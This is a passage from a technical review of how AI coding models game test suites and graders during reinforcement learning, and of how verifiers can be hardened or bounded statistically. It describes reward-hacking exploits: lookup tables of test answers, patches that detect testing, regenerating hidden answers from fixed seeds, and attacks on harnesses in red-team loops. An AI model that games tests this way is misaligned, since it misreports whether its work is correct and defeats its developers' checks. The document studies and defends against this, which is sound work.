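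Discarding tests that failed on the reference helped but did not make the judge reliable. Of the remaining tests that the judge had marked as blocking a wrong patch, 42 could be checked by running them, and 16 of those let the wrong patch through. Because of a mistake by Rajan, the repair program had also loaded the wrong file in these runs, so most of its tests targeted patches the audit had not confirmed. The program raised no error, and Rajan found the problem only by running each test on the patch it was supposed to block.

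Repair worked much better once both conditions were checked by execution. By the third version of the paper, Rajan had working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes found in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data and for all nine found in Open-SWE-Traces. Each test shows only that the suite now rejects one particular wrong program, and the suite may still accept others.

Human effort doesn't remove that problem either. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing it for version 2. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from that version, and Sonnet 5.5 exploited 23 of them. One of its patches was a table of the 16 tested queries, much like Program B. Another was supposed to make a program reject unsafe arguments, but the program rejected only the two in the tests.

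### Does a stronger suite train a better model?

Programming contests are a good place to study this question because most problems come with several correct solutions written by people. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs meant to make slow or careless solutions fail. For example, a brute-force program that adds up the distances from each node of a tree to its root is fast on most random trees but very slow on a tree that is one long chain. The team took the expected outputs from up to eight human solutions and kept them only when two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

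They compared the new tests with those in TACO, an existing dataset, using official contest verdicts as the standard of correctness. The figures are averages over four levels of difficulty:

| Programs written by | Hacked share, TACO | Hacked share, new tests | Correct programs rejected, TACO | Correct programs rejected, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39% | 21% | 21% | 8% |
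| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 30% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 7% | 25% | 4% |
| People | 19% | 21% | 19% | 7% |

The new suite made both kinds of error less often on the models' programs. But on the hardest problems, 44% of the 7-billion-parameter model's accepted programs were still wrong, down from 82%. The hacked share rose slightly for human programs.

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each suite, and tested the results on 105 other problems:

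| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with the new tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The models trained on the two suites differ by 2.5 percentage points with one attempt, which is fewer than three problems out of 105, and by the equivalent of eight problems with ten attempts. Each result comes from one training run, and He and colleagues picked the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps, so chance may explain much of the one-attempt difference. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, training on randomly chosen solutions gave a lower one-attempt score (32.8%) than training only on rejected ones (34.0%), which is hard to explain unless differences of this size are partly noise.

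We also can't tell from the experiment which repair mattered. The new tests accept fewer wrong programs and reject far fewer correct ones, and either change could help training.

Zhang found almost no such benefit on short Python tasks, where most bugs got past the tests on only one task. Slow programs may be different, because a brute-force habit can pass weak tests on many contest problems. In He and colleagues' study, 30% of the wrong programs that the three models wrote failed because they were too slow. Rajan also cites a project called Arctic-SWE that reports gains from training after strengthening the tests for repository tasks.

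### Hardening a verifier by repeated attack

A developer can attack a verifier and repair it in a loop, without waiting for an audit. In the version by Zhong and colleagues, one model, the hacker, tries to pass without doing the task. A second model, the fixer, changes the verifier to block whatever worked, and a solver checks that a legitimate solution still passes. The hacker then attacks the changed verifier. Many of the attacks interfere with the harness instead of exploiting weak tests, but the loop treats both the same way.

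They first tried it on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer. Hardening cut the success rate of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro to zero, from 76% without hints and 62% with hints from published exploits.

The hardened verifier also rejected every honest solution. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference program as their solver, and it never called a standard function that most honest solutions need. The reference therefore still passed after the fixer blocked that function, just as the developers' own patch passes the invalid pylint test. After Zhong and colleagues relaxed two of the defences, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts, with no increase in successful attacks.

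A language model served as the solver on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. Hardening the tests reduced successful attacks without hints from 39% to 17%, but it also reduced accepted honest attempts from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task was to fix a logistic regression program, and its hardened tests compared the program's gradients with a reference. This blocked programs that faked success, but also rejected honest ones that had added a standard penalty term to the model.

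Zeng and colleagues largely avoided this loss. They first moved the verifier into a separate sandbox, which receives only the files the task is supposed to produce. They then ran the loop with a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and let the hacker read the verifier's code. Every repair had to pass a review, accept known honest solutions, and accept a new solution from a model that had seen neither the verifier's code nor the reference. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected the new one, because the repair left out a file that only the new solution needed.

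The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

| Verifier | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed after reading the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After the full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After the loop, without checks on repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

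Without the checks, the loop blocked more attacks but also rejected about a fifth of the honest work that the full loop accepted, so a developer who looked only at attack rates would choose the worse verifier.

Most attacks still worked when Opus 5 could read the verifier, and progress slowed as the loop continued. The success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only from 67.0% to 63.1% in the last five. A model in training normally can't read the verifier, so the 12.1% figure is closer to that case. But that figure comes from a model told to cheat, so it doesn't predict how often a model would cheat in training. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

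Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One Terminal-Bench task requires the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Zhong and colleagues point out that ordinary deletion leaves the same visible state inside the task's container. A test would need access to the underlying disk to tell the two apart.

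## Do coverage and mutation testing measure how gameable a test suite is?

Attacks and audits take a lot of work, and their results depend on who carries them out. Software engineers have long judged test suites by coverage and mutation score, which are easier to measure and don't require an attacker. A developer could compute both before training and drop the tasks that score badly, but this would help only if the scores reflect how easily a model can get wrong programs past the tests.

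*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) defines statement coverage as the fraction of a program's executable statements that a test suite runs. Branch coverage, which the paper calls decision coverage, is the fraction of the program's branches that the suite runs. An `if` has two branches, one for each outcome of its condition.

### Full coverage with a wrong program accepted

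Suppose the reference solution for the median task is this function:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

The three original tests all use lists of odd length, so they never reach the last line. They run four of the five statements in the function body (80%) and one of the two branches (50%). Here, low coverage correctly indicates a gap in the tests. Adding the test [4, 4] → 4 raises both figures to 100%. But Program A, which returns the larger of the two middle values, also returns 4 for this list, so the suite still accepts it.

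Coverage depends only on which lines run, so a test that called the function and ignored its output would add as much coverage as one that checked it. Measuring coverage on the submitted program instead of the reference would be even less useful here, because Program A has no branches and a single test runs all of it.

### Mutants and the mutation score

Mutation testing plants errors in a correct program and counts how many the tests catch. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a different constant or a negated condition. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Some changes don't affect the output for any input, so no test can kill these equivalent mutants. The score leaves them out:

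mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Here are six mutants of the median function and three suites, each adding one test to the last:

| Change to the reference | Three original tests | Plus [4, 4] → 4 | Plus [1, 3, 5, 7] → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n % 2 == 1` becomes `n % 2 != 1` | killed | killed | killed |
| `return s[n // 2]` becomes `return s[n // 2 - 1]` | killed | killed | killed |
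| Last line subtracts the two values instead of adding them | survives | killed | killed |
| Last line multiplies by 2 instead of dividing | survives | killed | killed |
| Last line uses `n // 2 - 0` instead of `n // 2 - 1` | survives | survives | killed |
| `n % 2 == 1` becomes `n % 2 >= 1` | equivalent | equivalent | equivalent |
| Mutation score | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% |

The fifth mutant averages the upper middle value with itself, so it returns the same result as Program A on every list. The score of 80% therefore shows a gap in the tests that full coverage did not show. The last mutant is equivalent to the original program because the remainder is always 0 or 1. No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so researchers inspect the surviving mutants by hand or use an approximation.

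The two measures can differ greatly. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, had a model write tests for a HumanEval task in Java. The tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but killed only 4% of the mutants. In another task, checking whether a date is valid, the model's tests for April typically tried day 0 and days from 2 onwards but often left out 1 April, the date needed to catch a mutant that rejected the first of the month.

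Mutation testing uses small changes to a correct program as a substitute for real mistakes. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward defended this idea in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) with two assumptions. The competent-programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a wrong program usually differs from a right one by a few small errors. The coupling effect is that tests that catch all the small errors will also catch more complex ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes cite earlier work that supports the coupling effect. In that work, test suites that detected many single-line faults also detected many faults spread over several lines.

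### Do the scores predict real faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by picking at random from the developers' tests. They measured each suite's effectiveness by the mutants it killed. For four of the programs, suites with higher coverage were clearly more effective, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero once size was held constant. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find under-tested code, but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

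Their study measured effectiveness with mutants, so it can't show whether mutants are a good substitute for real faults. Just and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 357 real faults from five Java programs. They found a moderate to strong correlation between killing mutants and detecting real faults, according to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, a 2020 review by Chen, Gopinath and colleagues. The correlation was stronger than the one for statement coverage. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues studied 231 of the same faults and found that the correlation became weak or negligible among suites of the same size.

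Chen and colleagues argue that the 2018 comparison was misleading. A suite either detects a particular fault or doesn't, and if nearly every suite detects it, no score can correlate strongly with detection. Of the 6,068 tests available for one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 detect it. A suite made up of a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so the correlation can't exceed about 0.56. For 15% of the 231 faults, the limit at this suite size was below 0.1.

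Chen and colleagues point out that developers don't build test suites by picking tests at random until they have a certain number. In their data, suites built to kill a given share of mutants detected more real faults than suites built to reach the same level of coverage. The mutation-based suites were also much larger, so this comparison alone doesn't show that mutants are better targets. Still, a low mutation score is a reasonable warning that a suite will miss the kinds of bugs people write.

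Language models can now write mutants that resemble these bugs more closely. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, showed a model examples of similar real bugs and fine-tuned it on mutants that behaved like real bugs. They tested it on 1,991 real Java bugs, checking whether the tests that reveal a bug also detect the mutants made from the same code. The detection rate was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier tools. But the mutants and the bugs still failed rather different tests, with an average overlap of 0.38, where 1 means they fail exactly the same tests.

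### From a mutation score to a false-positive rate

All of this evidence concerns mistakes made by people. A developer training a model needs to know how often the suite accepts the model's mistakes. The mutation score is the share of wrong programs that the suite rejects when the wrong programs are mutants, so

1 − mutation score = P(R = 1 | c = 0), for a program drawn at random from the mutants

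This is a false-positive rate, and for the median suite with four tests it is 20%. But the rate depends on which wrong programs the model writes, so this figure applies to training only if the model's mistakes pass about as often as the mutants do.

The comparison is reasonable for a mistake like Program A, which behaves exactly like one of the mutants. Program B, the lookup table, isn't close to a correct program, so the competent-programmer hypothesis doesn't hold for it. The coupling effect doesn't apply either, because Program B isn't a combination of small errors in the reference. The five-test suite kills every non-equivalent mutant in the table above, yet it accepts a version of Program B with five entries.

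Training makes the mismatch worse because it reinforces whatever passes. Suppose a suite has a mutation score of 95%. At first, 99% of a model's wrong programs pass at the same 5% rate as mutants, and the other 1% are lookup tables, which always pass. The false-positive rate is then about 6%, but lookup tables make up 17% of the wrong programs that pass. If training makes them half of all wrong programs, the false-positive rate rises to 52.5%. The mutation score stays at 95% because neither the tests nor the reference has changed.

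### Mutants written to pass the tests

Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, measured how much it matters whether a language model can see the tests when it writes a mutant. They gave five models the description and reference solution for each task in HumanEval and MBPP and asked for one version of the solution with a subtle bug. In one condition, the prompt also included the benchmark's original tests, which the mutant had to pass. A mutant was a success if it passed all the original tests but failed at least one of the many extra tests in the extended versions of the benchmarks. The success rate is the share of successes among all generated mutants, including those that don't run.

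On HumanEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate was 12.2% without the tests and 87.8% with them. The rate for mutmut, a conventional tool that applies fixed rules, was 4.4%. On MBPP, Gemini's rate was 23.0% without the tests and 79.1% with them, and mutmut's was 5.7%.

The HumanEval counts also give a false-positive rate for the original tests. The table leaves out mutants that didn't run or timed out, along with those that passed the extra tests too, since some of these may be equivalent:

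| Source of the wrong programs | Accepted by the original tests | Rejected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutmut | 126 | 1,473 | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tests | 20 | 143 | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the tests | 144 | 4 | 97.3% |

The tests are the same in every row, so a developer who relied on mutmut would estimate a false-positive rate of 8% for a suite that accepts nearly all of the wrong programs in the last row. The prompt for those programs asked for a minimal, realistic change and ruled out arbitrary "magic numbers", so they weren't lookup tables. Even when wrong programs stay close to the reference, a mutation score can badly underestimate how many will pass if they were written to pass the tests.

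A model doesn't need to see all the tests in advance. In another experiment, Gemini started without them but got up to two more attempts. If a mutant failed an original test, the researchers showed Gemini the input, the mutant's output and the expected output. Gemini's success rate rose from 12.2% to 83.5%. In RLVR a model usually gets only a verdict on each attempt, which contains much less information, but it makes a very large number of attempts.

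The 97.3% figure shows what the tests allow a capable model to do when it is asked to plant a bug and given the correct solution. It doesn't predict how often a model trying to solve the task would write such a program. The result also depends on the model's ability, since GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded on only 31.7% of the HumanEval tasks even when it saw the tests. Most of the successful mutants weren't especially hard to catch. For the models that saw the tests, the median successful mutant failed roughly 10–30% of the extended tests, about the same as for models that didn't see them.

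Some mutants also passed the extended tests. Gemini wrote 65 of these across the two benchmarks when it could see the original tests. One of the researchers reviewed all 65 by hand and judged 49 to be real bugs and 9 to be equivalent to the reference. In one task, the function counts how often one string occurs inside another, and even the extended tests never try an empty string. The other 7 differed from the reference only where the task description was unclear, so whether they are wrong depends on the choice of c.

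Kiele and colleagues suggest using such mutants to find missing tests. This can be faster than the conventional method, even though it requires running a model. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took 36.6 seconds per successful HumanEval mutant, while mutmut took 54.0 seconds because so few of its mutants succeeded. But most projects have no larger test suite to confirm that a surviving mutant is wrong, so a person has to judge whether it is.

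### Changing the output instead of the code

Rajan applied the idea of mutation to tasks where the submission is a scientific result, such as a fitted parameter or a reconstructed map. He corrupted the reference outputs for 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science by rescaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting them short or replacing numbers with invalid values. He then ran all 780 corrupted outputs through the tasks' real graders.

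Five of the 40 graders were too loose. Four accepted outputs that were wrong by more than the task's stated precision. The fifth checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to a submission in which every optimum's location was an invalid number.

None of Rajan's attacks had beaten any of these five graders. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had made a few single attempts on each task, sometimes after reading the tests. An agent running the same model also spent up to an hour per task mapping out the grader and trying several kinds of attack. It finished its runs on four of the five tasks and passed none of them. The single attempts did beat one other task in the benchmark by regenerating the hidden answer from the grader's fixed random seed, a flaw that corrupting a correct output would not reveal.

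The two methods find different faults because an attacker looks for a way to avoid the work. One of the loose graders accepts a map of magnetic susceptibility with every value multiplied by 1.34, but a model must produce a nearly correct map to exploit this. Such a tolerance can still matter in training. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, accepting answers within 10% of the right one stopped accuracy from improving further. Rajan repaired four of the five graders but left the susceptibility grader unchanged, because only a specialist could say how large an error the method should allow. The numbers are small, but they show that a grader can resist attack and still accept wrong answers.

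### Rewarding a test writer for killing mutants

If killing mutants makes a suite better, a model could learn to write tests with the mutation score as its reward. In Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, the model writes tests one at a time, and each test earns credit only for mutants that no earlier test has killed:

credit for test t = sum of the weights of the mutants that test t kills and tests 1 to t − 1 do not

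Mutants in more complex code have higher weights. A test that kills no new mutants gets a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer. A test that fails to run also gets a penalty, and it ends the suite. With equal weights, the test [3, 1, 2] → 2 would get a reward of 2 on the median mutants above. The next test, [5] → 5, would get a penalty. Then [4, 4] → 4 would get 2, and [1, 3, 5, 7] → 4 would get 1.

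The researchers used GRPO to train CodeRM-8B, an existing test-writing model. After training, its tests killed 74.0% of the mutants on HumanEval+, up from 45.5%, and the average suite shrank from 7.6 tests to 6.1. Without the rule that only new kills count, they killed about 65%. Without the penalty for redundant tests, suites more than doubled in length.

The mutation score is itself a proxy, because a mutant counts as wrong whenever it behaves differently from the reference. The test writer can therefore earn credit for a test that rejects correct programs over a harmless difference. The trained model already had trouble writing valid tests, with a pass rate of only 74.9% on the HumanEval+ reference solutions.

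Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the suites could pick out correct programs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 10 programs for each HumanEval+ task, and each suite was used to choose one. The trained model's tests led to a correct choice on 48.8% of tasks, compared with 45.7% for CodeRM-8B's tests and 70.1% for a perfect selector. With 20 programs per task, the trained model's advantage over CodeRM-8B was 1.2 percentage points, or two tasks out of 164. A 28.5-point gain in mutation score thus came with a gain of at most 3.1 points in choosing correct programs.

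The comparison with Qwen3-14B, a larger general-purpose model, is stronger evidence against the mutation score as a measure of test quality. Qwen3-14B's tests killed 58.7% of the mutants, 13 points more than CodeRM-8B's, and the reference solutions passed them slightly more often. Yet they were less likely than CodeRM-8B's tests to select a correct program, by 1.2 points with 10 programs per task and by 6.1 points with 20.

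## Can the share of accepted errors be bounded?

A mutation score doesn't limit how many wrong programs a suite will accept, because a model's wrong programs may not resemble mutants. Statistical bounds can hold whatever the wrong programs look like, but they depend on how the tests were chosen, which responses were checked, and how far the policy has moved since. Skalse and colleagues left to future work the question of when a hackable proxy is safe in a probabilistic sense or under limited optimisation, and these bounds give a partial answer.

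### Random tests of a finished program

Suppose a program is finished, and a tester then draws n inputs at random, independently and from the same distribution as the inputs in real use. If the program is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs, each draw misses the fault with probability at most 1 − ε, so

P(the program passes all n tests) ≤ (1 − ε)^n

For ε = 0.01, this probability first drops below 5% at n = 299. If a program passes 299 random tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of inputs. Worse programs usually fail sooner. For example, if Program A is wrong on half of all random lists, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests.

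The 95% is the probability that the 299 tests reject a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, so most accepted programs can still be wrong. Suppose a model solves a hard prompt in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and all its other programs are wrong on exactly 1% of inputs. The tests accept about 5% of the 999 wrong programs, or about 50, so about 98% of the accepted programs are wrong.

Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, discussed an example of the same formula, in which 45 tests give 90% confidence that a program is right on at least 95% of inputs. He thought 45 tests were far too few and that the number should grow with the size of the program and its input domain. The formula is correct, but a large program can be right on 95% of inputs and still have a feature that never works, as long as few inputs use it.

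His objection about the input distribution is harder to answer. Testers often don't know how people will use a program, and uniformly random inputs may look nothing like real ones. Hamlet's example is a program that processes radar signals, which have a structure that almost all random inputs lack.

### When the program comes after the tests

Hamlet also imagined the programmer as an antagonist who knows the tests and adjusts an incorrect program to pass them. Program B is such a program. The formula doesn't apply to it, because a table with the answers to 299 known tests is certain to pass them.

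Searching through many programs causes a milder version of this problem. If a million programs are each wrong on 1% of inputs, about 50,000 of them will pass 299 random tests. To cover K candidates chosen before the draw, we can add up their chances of passing, which is called a union bound, and require K × (1 − ε)^n to be at most 0.05. Since (1 − ε)^n is never more than e^(−εn), it is enough that

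n ≥ (ln K + ln 20) / ε

For a million candidates and ε = 0.01, this gives about 1,700 tests. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69.

In reinforcement learning on a fixed suite, the candidates aren't chosen in advance, because each verdict influences what the model writes next. The safest approach is to count every program the model could write. There are 2^2000 programs of 2,000 bits, or 250 characters, which is less than twice the length of the reference median function. Covering them all takes about 139,000 tests.

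This is a simple case of an Occam bound. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer and three colleagues showed that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is enough for learning in Leslie Valiant's sense, which requires a learner to find, with high probability, a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small fraction of new cases. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthens a partial converse from 1990. Here, the tests are the observations and the program is the hypothesis. A 250-character program is too short to store 139,000 unrelated answers, so if it passes that many random tests, it almost certainly works on nearly all other inputs too.

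Shortness matters here only because it limits the number of candidates. A million very long programs, fixed in advance, need the same 1,700 tests as a million short ones. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) therefore disputes the common view that such results explain why simpler rules are better.

We can sometimes use a smaller count of possible programs. Suppose the model learns about a prompt's tests only through verdicts, and everything else about the run is fixed, including its random numbers and the tests for other prompts. The programs the model writes for this prompt then depend only on the earlier verdicts for it. If the model writes 16 responses to the prompt in each of ten passes through the data, it receives 160 verdicts, so it could have written at most 2^160 different programs.

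| Programs covered | Number | Random tests needed for ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One program, finished before the draw | 1 | 299 |
| A list fixed before the draw | 1 million | about 1,700 |
| Every program that 160 verdicts could lead to | 2^160 | about 11,400 |
| Every program of 2,000 bits | 2^2000 | about 139,000 |

The count of 2^160 no longer holds if the prompt shows some of the tests or the harness returns error messages. All these figures also hold only if the tests are truly random. If a generator produces 139,000 tests from one short seed, a short program can contain the seed and regenerate them. One of the wrong patches in Rajan's audit exploited fixed seeds in a similar way.

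Developers can avoid the larger counts by drawing fresh tests after the model writes each response. The program then can't depend on the tests, so 299 are enough for that program, however long training has lasted. Fresh tests also turn a systematic error into a random one. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes about 5% of the time and earns an average reward of about 0.05, while a correct program always earns 1. The advantage is smaller for rarer faults, since a program that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs still passes 74% of the time.

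Each new test needs an expected answer. Hamlet asked who would examine a million results, and suggested comparing the outputs of two independently written programs. A reference solution can also supply the answers, but any bugs in it can make some of them wrong.

### Rare inputs and deliberate triggers

All the bounds so far concern the average error rate over inputs, so they give little protection against faults on rare inputs, which can be as serious as a medical device giving the wrong dose. A program that is wrong on one input in a million passes 299 random tests with probability 99.97%, and 139,000 tests with probability 87%.

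Hamlet adapted a counting argument of Valiant's and interpreted the result as the probability that a program has no failures at all, rather than just a low failure rate. He assumed nothing about how often failures occur. But the argument covers only failures that each randomly drawn test has at least some minimum probability of finding. For a claimed 99% probability of correctness, that minimum is 1%, so a program with a rarer failure can pass all the tests more often than the claim suggests.

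Hamlet considered sampling separately within categories of input to cover important rare inputs that overall sampling would neglect. This helps only if the tester can identify those categories. With 20 categories, the tester would need about 600 tests in each, or 12,000 in total, to show by a union bound, with 95% confidence, that the program is wrong on fewer than 1% of the inputs in every category.

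Random tests offer little protection against a deliberate trigger, because someone chooses the input instead of drawing it at random. Suppose a program gives a wrong median only when the list contains one particular 64-bit number. Random tests will almost never include that number, but anyone who knows it can cause the fault every time. A program can also behave differently whenever it detects a test, as the Astropy patch in Rajan's audit did. No number of random inputs helps in that case, because the program's behaviour under test isn't a sample of its behaviour in use.

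### Estimating what the next test will find

The bounds above use only whether each test passes or fails. We can get more information by looking at which code each test reaches. *STADS* (2018), by Marcel Böhme, treats testing as a search for new species. A tester who keeps reaching new code can infer that much of the program's code is still unreached, just as an ecologist who keeps finding new species can infer that many are still undiscovered. The method is meant for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

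When no test has found a bug yet, the residual risk is the probability that the next one will. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, bound it in two steps:

residual risk ≤ probability that the next test reaches something new ≤ expected number of new things it reaches

The usual estimate of the last quantity, described in The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It is the number of code elements that exactly one test has reached, divided by the number of tests. If 10,000 random inputs have run and three code elements were each reached by only one of them, the estimate is 0.03%.

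This estimate can be far too high because one input often reaches many new elements together. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the hundredth test enters a rarely used part of the program, and the number of elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is useless as a limit on a probability because no probability exceeds 1. They count the tests that reached at least one element seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. On real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of the older one's.

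For accepted errors, underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, which only wastes testing time. Lee and Böhme's first inequality holds because their definition counts an undiscovered bug as something new, but the estimator tracks only code. Program A has no branches, so the second random list runs no new code and the estimate falls to zero, even if no list of even length has come up yet.

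The statistics also assume that tests are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by adapting their inputs to what earlier ones reached. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that the standard estimators then substantially underestimate the risk, so an engineer may need to test for orders of magnitude longer than estimated. In RLVR on a fixed suite, the program adapts instead of the inputs, so an estimate for one finished program doesn't carry over to the next one the model writes.

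### Auditing accepted responses

The hacked share is a property of a policy, so tests of a single program don't measure it. A developer can bound it by drawing m accepted responses at random and finding out whether each is correct. If the hacked share is q, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − q)^m. Setting this to 5% shows that if the audit finds no errors, the hacked share is below about 3/m at 95% confidence. With 300 responses, the limit is about 1% if the audit finds no errors and 1.6% if it finds one.

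The audit also gives a lower limit on the true success rate, J_C, which the tests alone can't provide. If the verifier accepts 60% of responses and fewer than 1% of those are wrong, then J_C is above 59.4%. This holds even if some tests are invalid, because correct responses that the verifier rejects can only raise J_C.

The calculation assumes that the auditor is always right. If the auditor notices only 80% of errors, an audit that finds none supports a limit of 3/(0.8m), or 1.25% for 300 responses. Disagreement about what counts as an error can matter far more than sample size. For example, larger samples would not have settled the disagreement between the two audits of DeepSWE.

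The limit applies only to the policy that wrote the responses, and only if the developer chose that policy before seeing the audit. Suppose a developer audits 299 responses from each of 20 checkpoints, all with a hacked share of 1%, and releases one whose audit finds no hacks. Each checkpoint has about a 5% chance of a clean audit, so the chance that at least one has a clean audit is 64%. To keep that chance below 5% using a union bound, the developer would need to audit about 600 responses from each checkpoint.

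The overall hacked share can also be low when all of one prompt's accepted responses are wrong. For example, it can be below 1% if that prompt supplies 0.5% of the accepted responses.

### Carrying a bound over to a later policy

An audit of one policy also limits the share of accepted errors after further training, as long as no response to any prompt becomes more than M times as likely. Under that condition, the total probability of accepted errors can grow by at most a factor of M. Suppose an audit shows that fewer than 0.6% of a policy's responses are accepted errors. If M is 3, fewer than 1.8% of the later policy's responses are accepted errors. If the verifier accepts 90% of the later policy's responses, fewer than 2% of the accepted responses are wrong.

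Accepted errors can reach this limit. On the easier prompt in the earlier KL example, the best policy with almost no penalty makes every accepted response ten times as likely, so accepted errors grow exactly tenfold. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Laidlaw and colleagues mention as an alternative, have such a limit built in. A quantilizer draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution instead of always taking the best option. If it draws from the top tenth, M is 10.

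For ordinary training, M is hard to control because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 145 times as likely. A developer can compute the ratio for any sampled response, but a response outside the sample may have a larger one.

### From a gain in reward to a gain in correctness

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures drift with an average instead of a maximum. If w is a response's probability under the later policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, then χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. χ² and r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on those responses, together bound how much correctness can fall.

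First put both rewards on the same scale by subtracting their average under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the results R′ and c′. Their averages under the later policy are the standardised gains, G_R for acceptance and G_C for correctness. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Let u = c′ − r × R′, the part of correctness that the verdict doesn't predict. Under the reference policy, u has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
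2. Under the later policy, the average of u is G_C − r × G_R. This equals the average of (w − 1) × u under the reference policy.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that average is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)² times the average of u², which is √((1 − r²)χ²).

Therefore

G_C ≥ r × G_R − √((1 − r²)χ²)

Laidlaw and colleagues start from R′ − r × c′ instead and get

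G_C ≥ (G_R − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Their version is stronger whenever either version guarantees an improvement. The first version is stronger only when G_R is less than √((1 − r²)χ²) / (1 + r), in which case both limits are negative.

For an example, take the earlier reference policy with 30% correct responses, 6% accepted errors and 64% rejected responses, so that r is about 0.87. Suppose its correct responses are 1,000 equally likely programs. Here are three policies that training might produce:

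| Later policy | J_R | χ² | J_C is at least (first bound) | J_C is at least (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Actual J_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct, 10% accepted errors, proportions kept | 60% | 0.25 | 38.8% | 43.4% | 50% |
| 20% correct, 40% accepted errors | 60% | 2.05 | 18.0% | 19.6% | 20% |
| Always writes the same correct program | 100% | 3,332 | below 0 | below 0 | 100% |

In the first row, either bound is enough to prove that correctness has risen above 30%. The second row has the same acceptance rate but much more drift, and its bounds correctly allow for a fall in correctness. The last policy is perfect, but its bounds are uninformative because one program has become 3,333 times as likely.

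If the developer could treat the 1,000 correct programs as a single response, χ² for the last policy would be only 2.3, and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound would guarantee 61%. But to do that, the developer would need to know that the programs are all equally correct, which is much of what they wanted to find out.

G_R can never exceed √χ², the most that acceptance can gain from a given amount of drift. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees an improvement only if G_R is more than √(1 − r²) times this maximum. This threshold is 49% of the maximum when r is 0.87, but 91% when r is 0.42, as in the earlier example with harder prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards, but their bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy.

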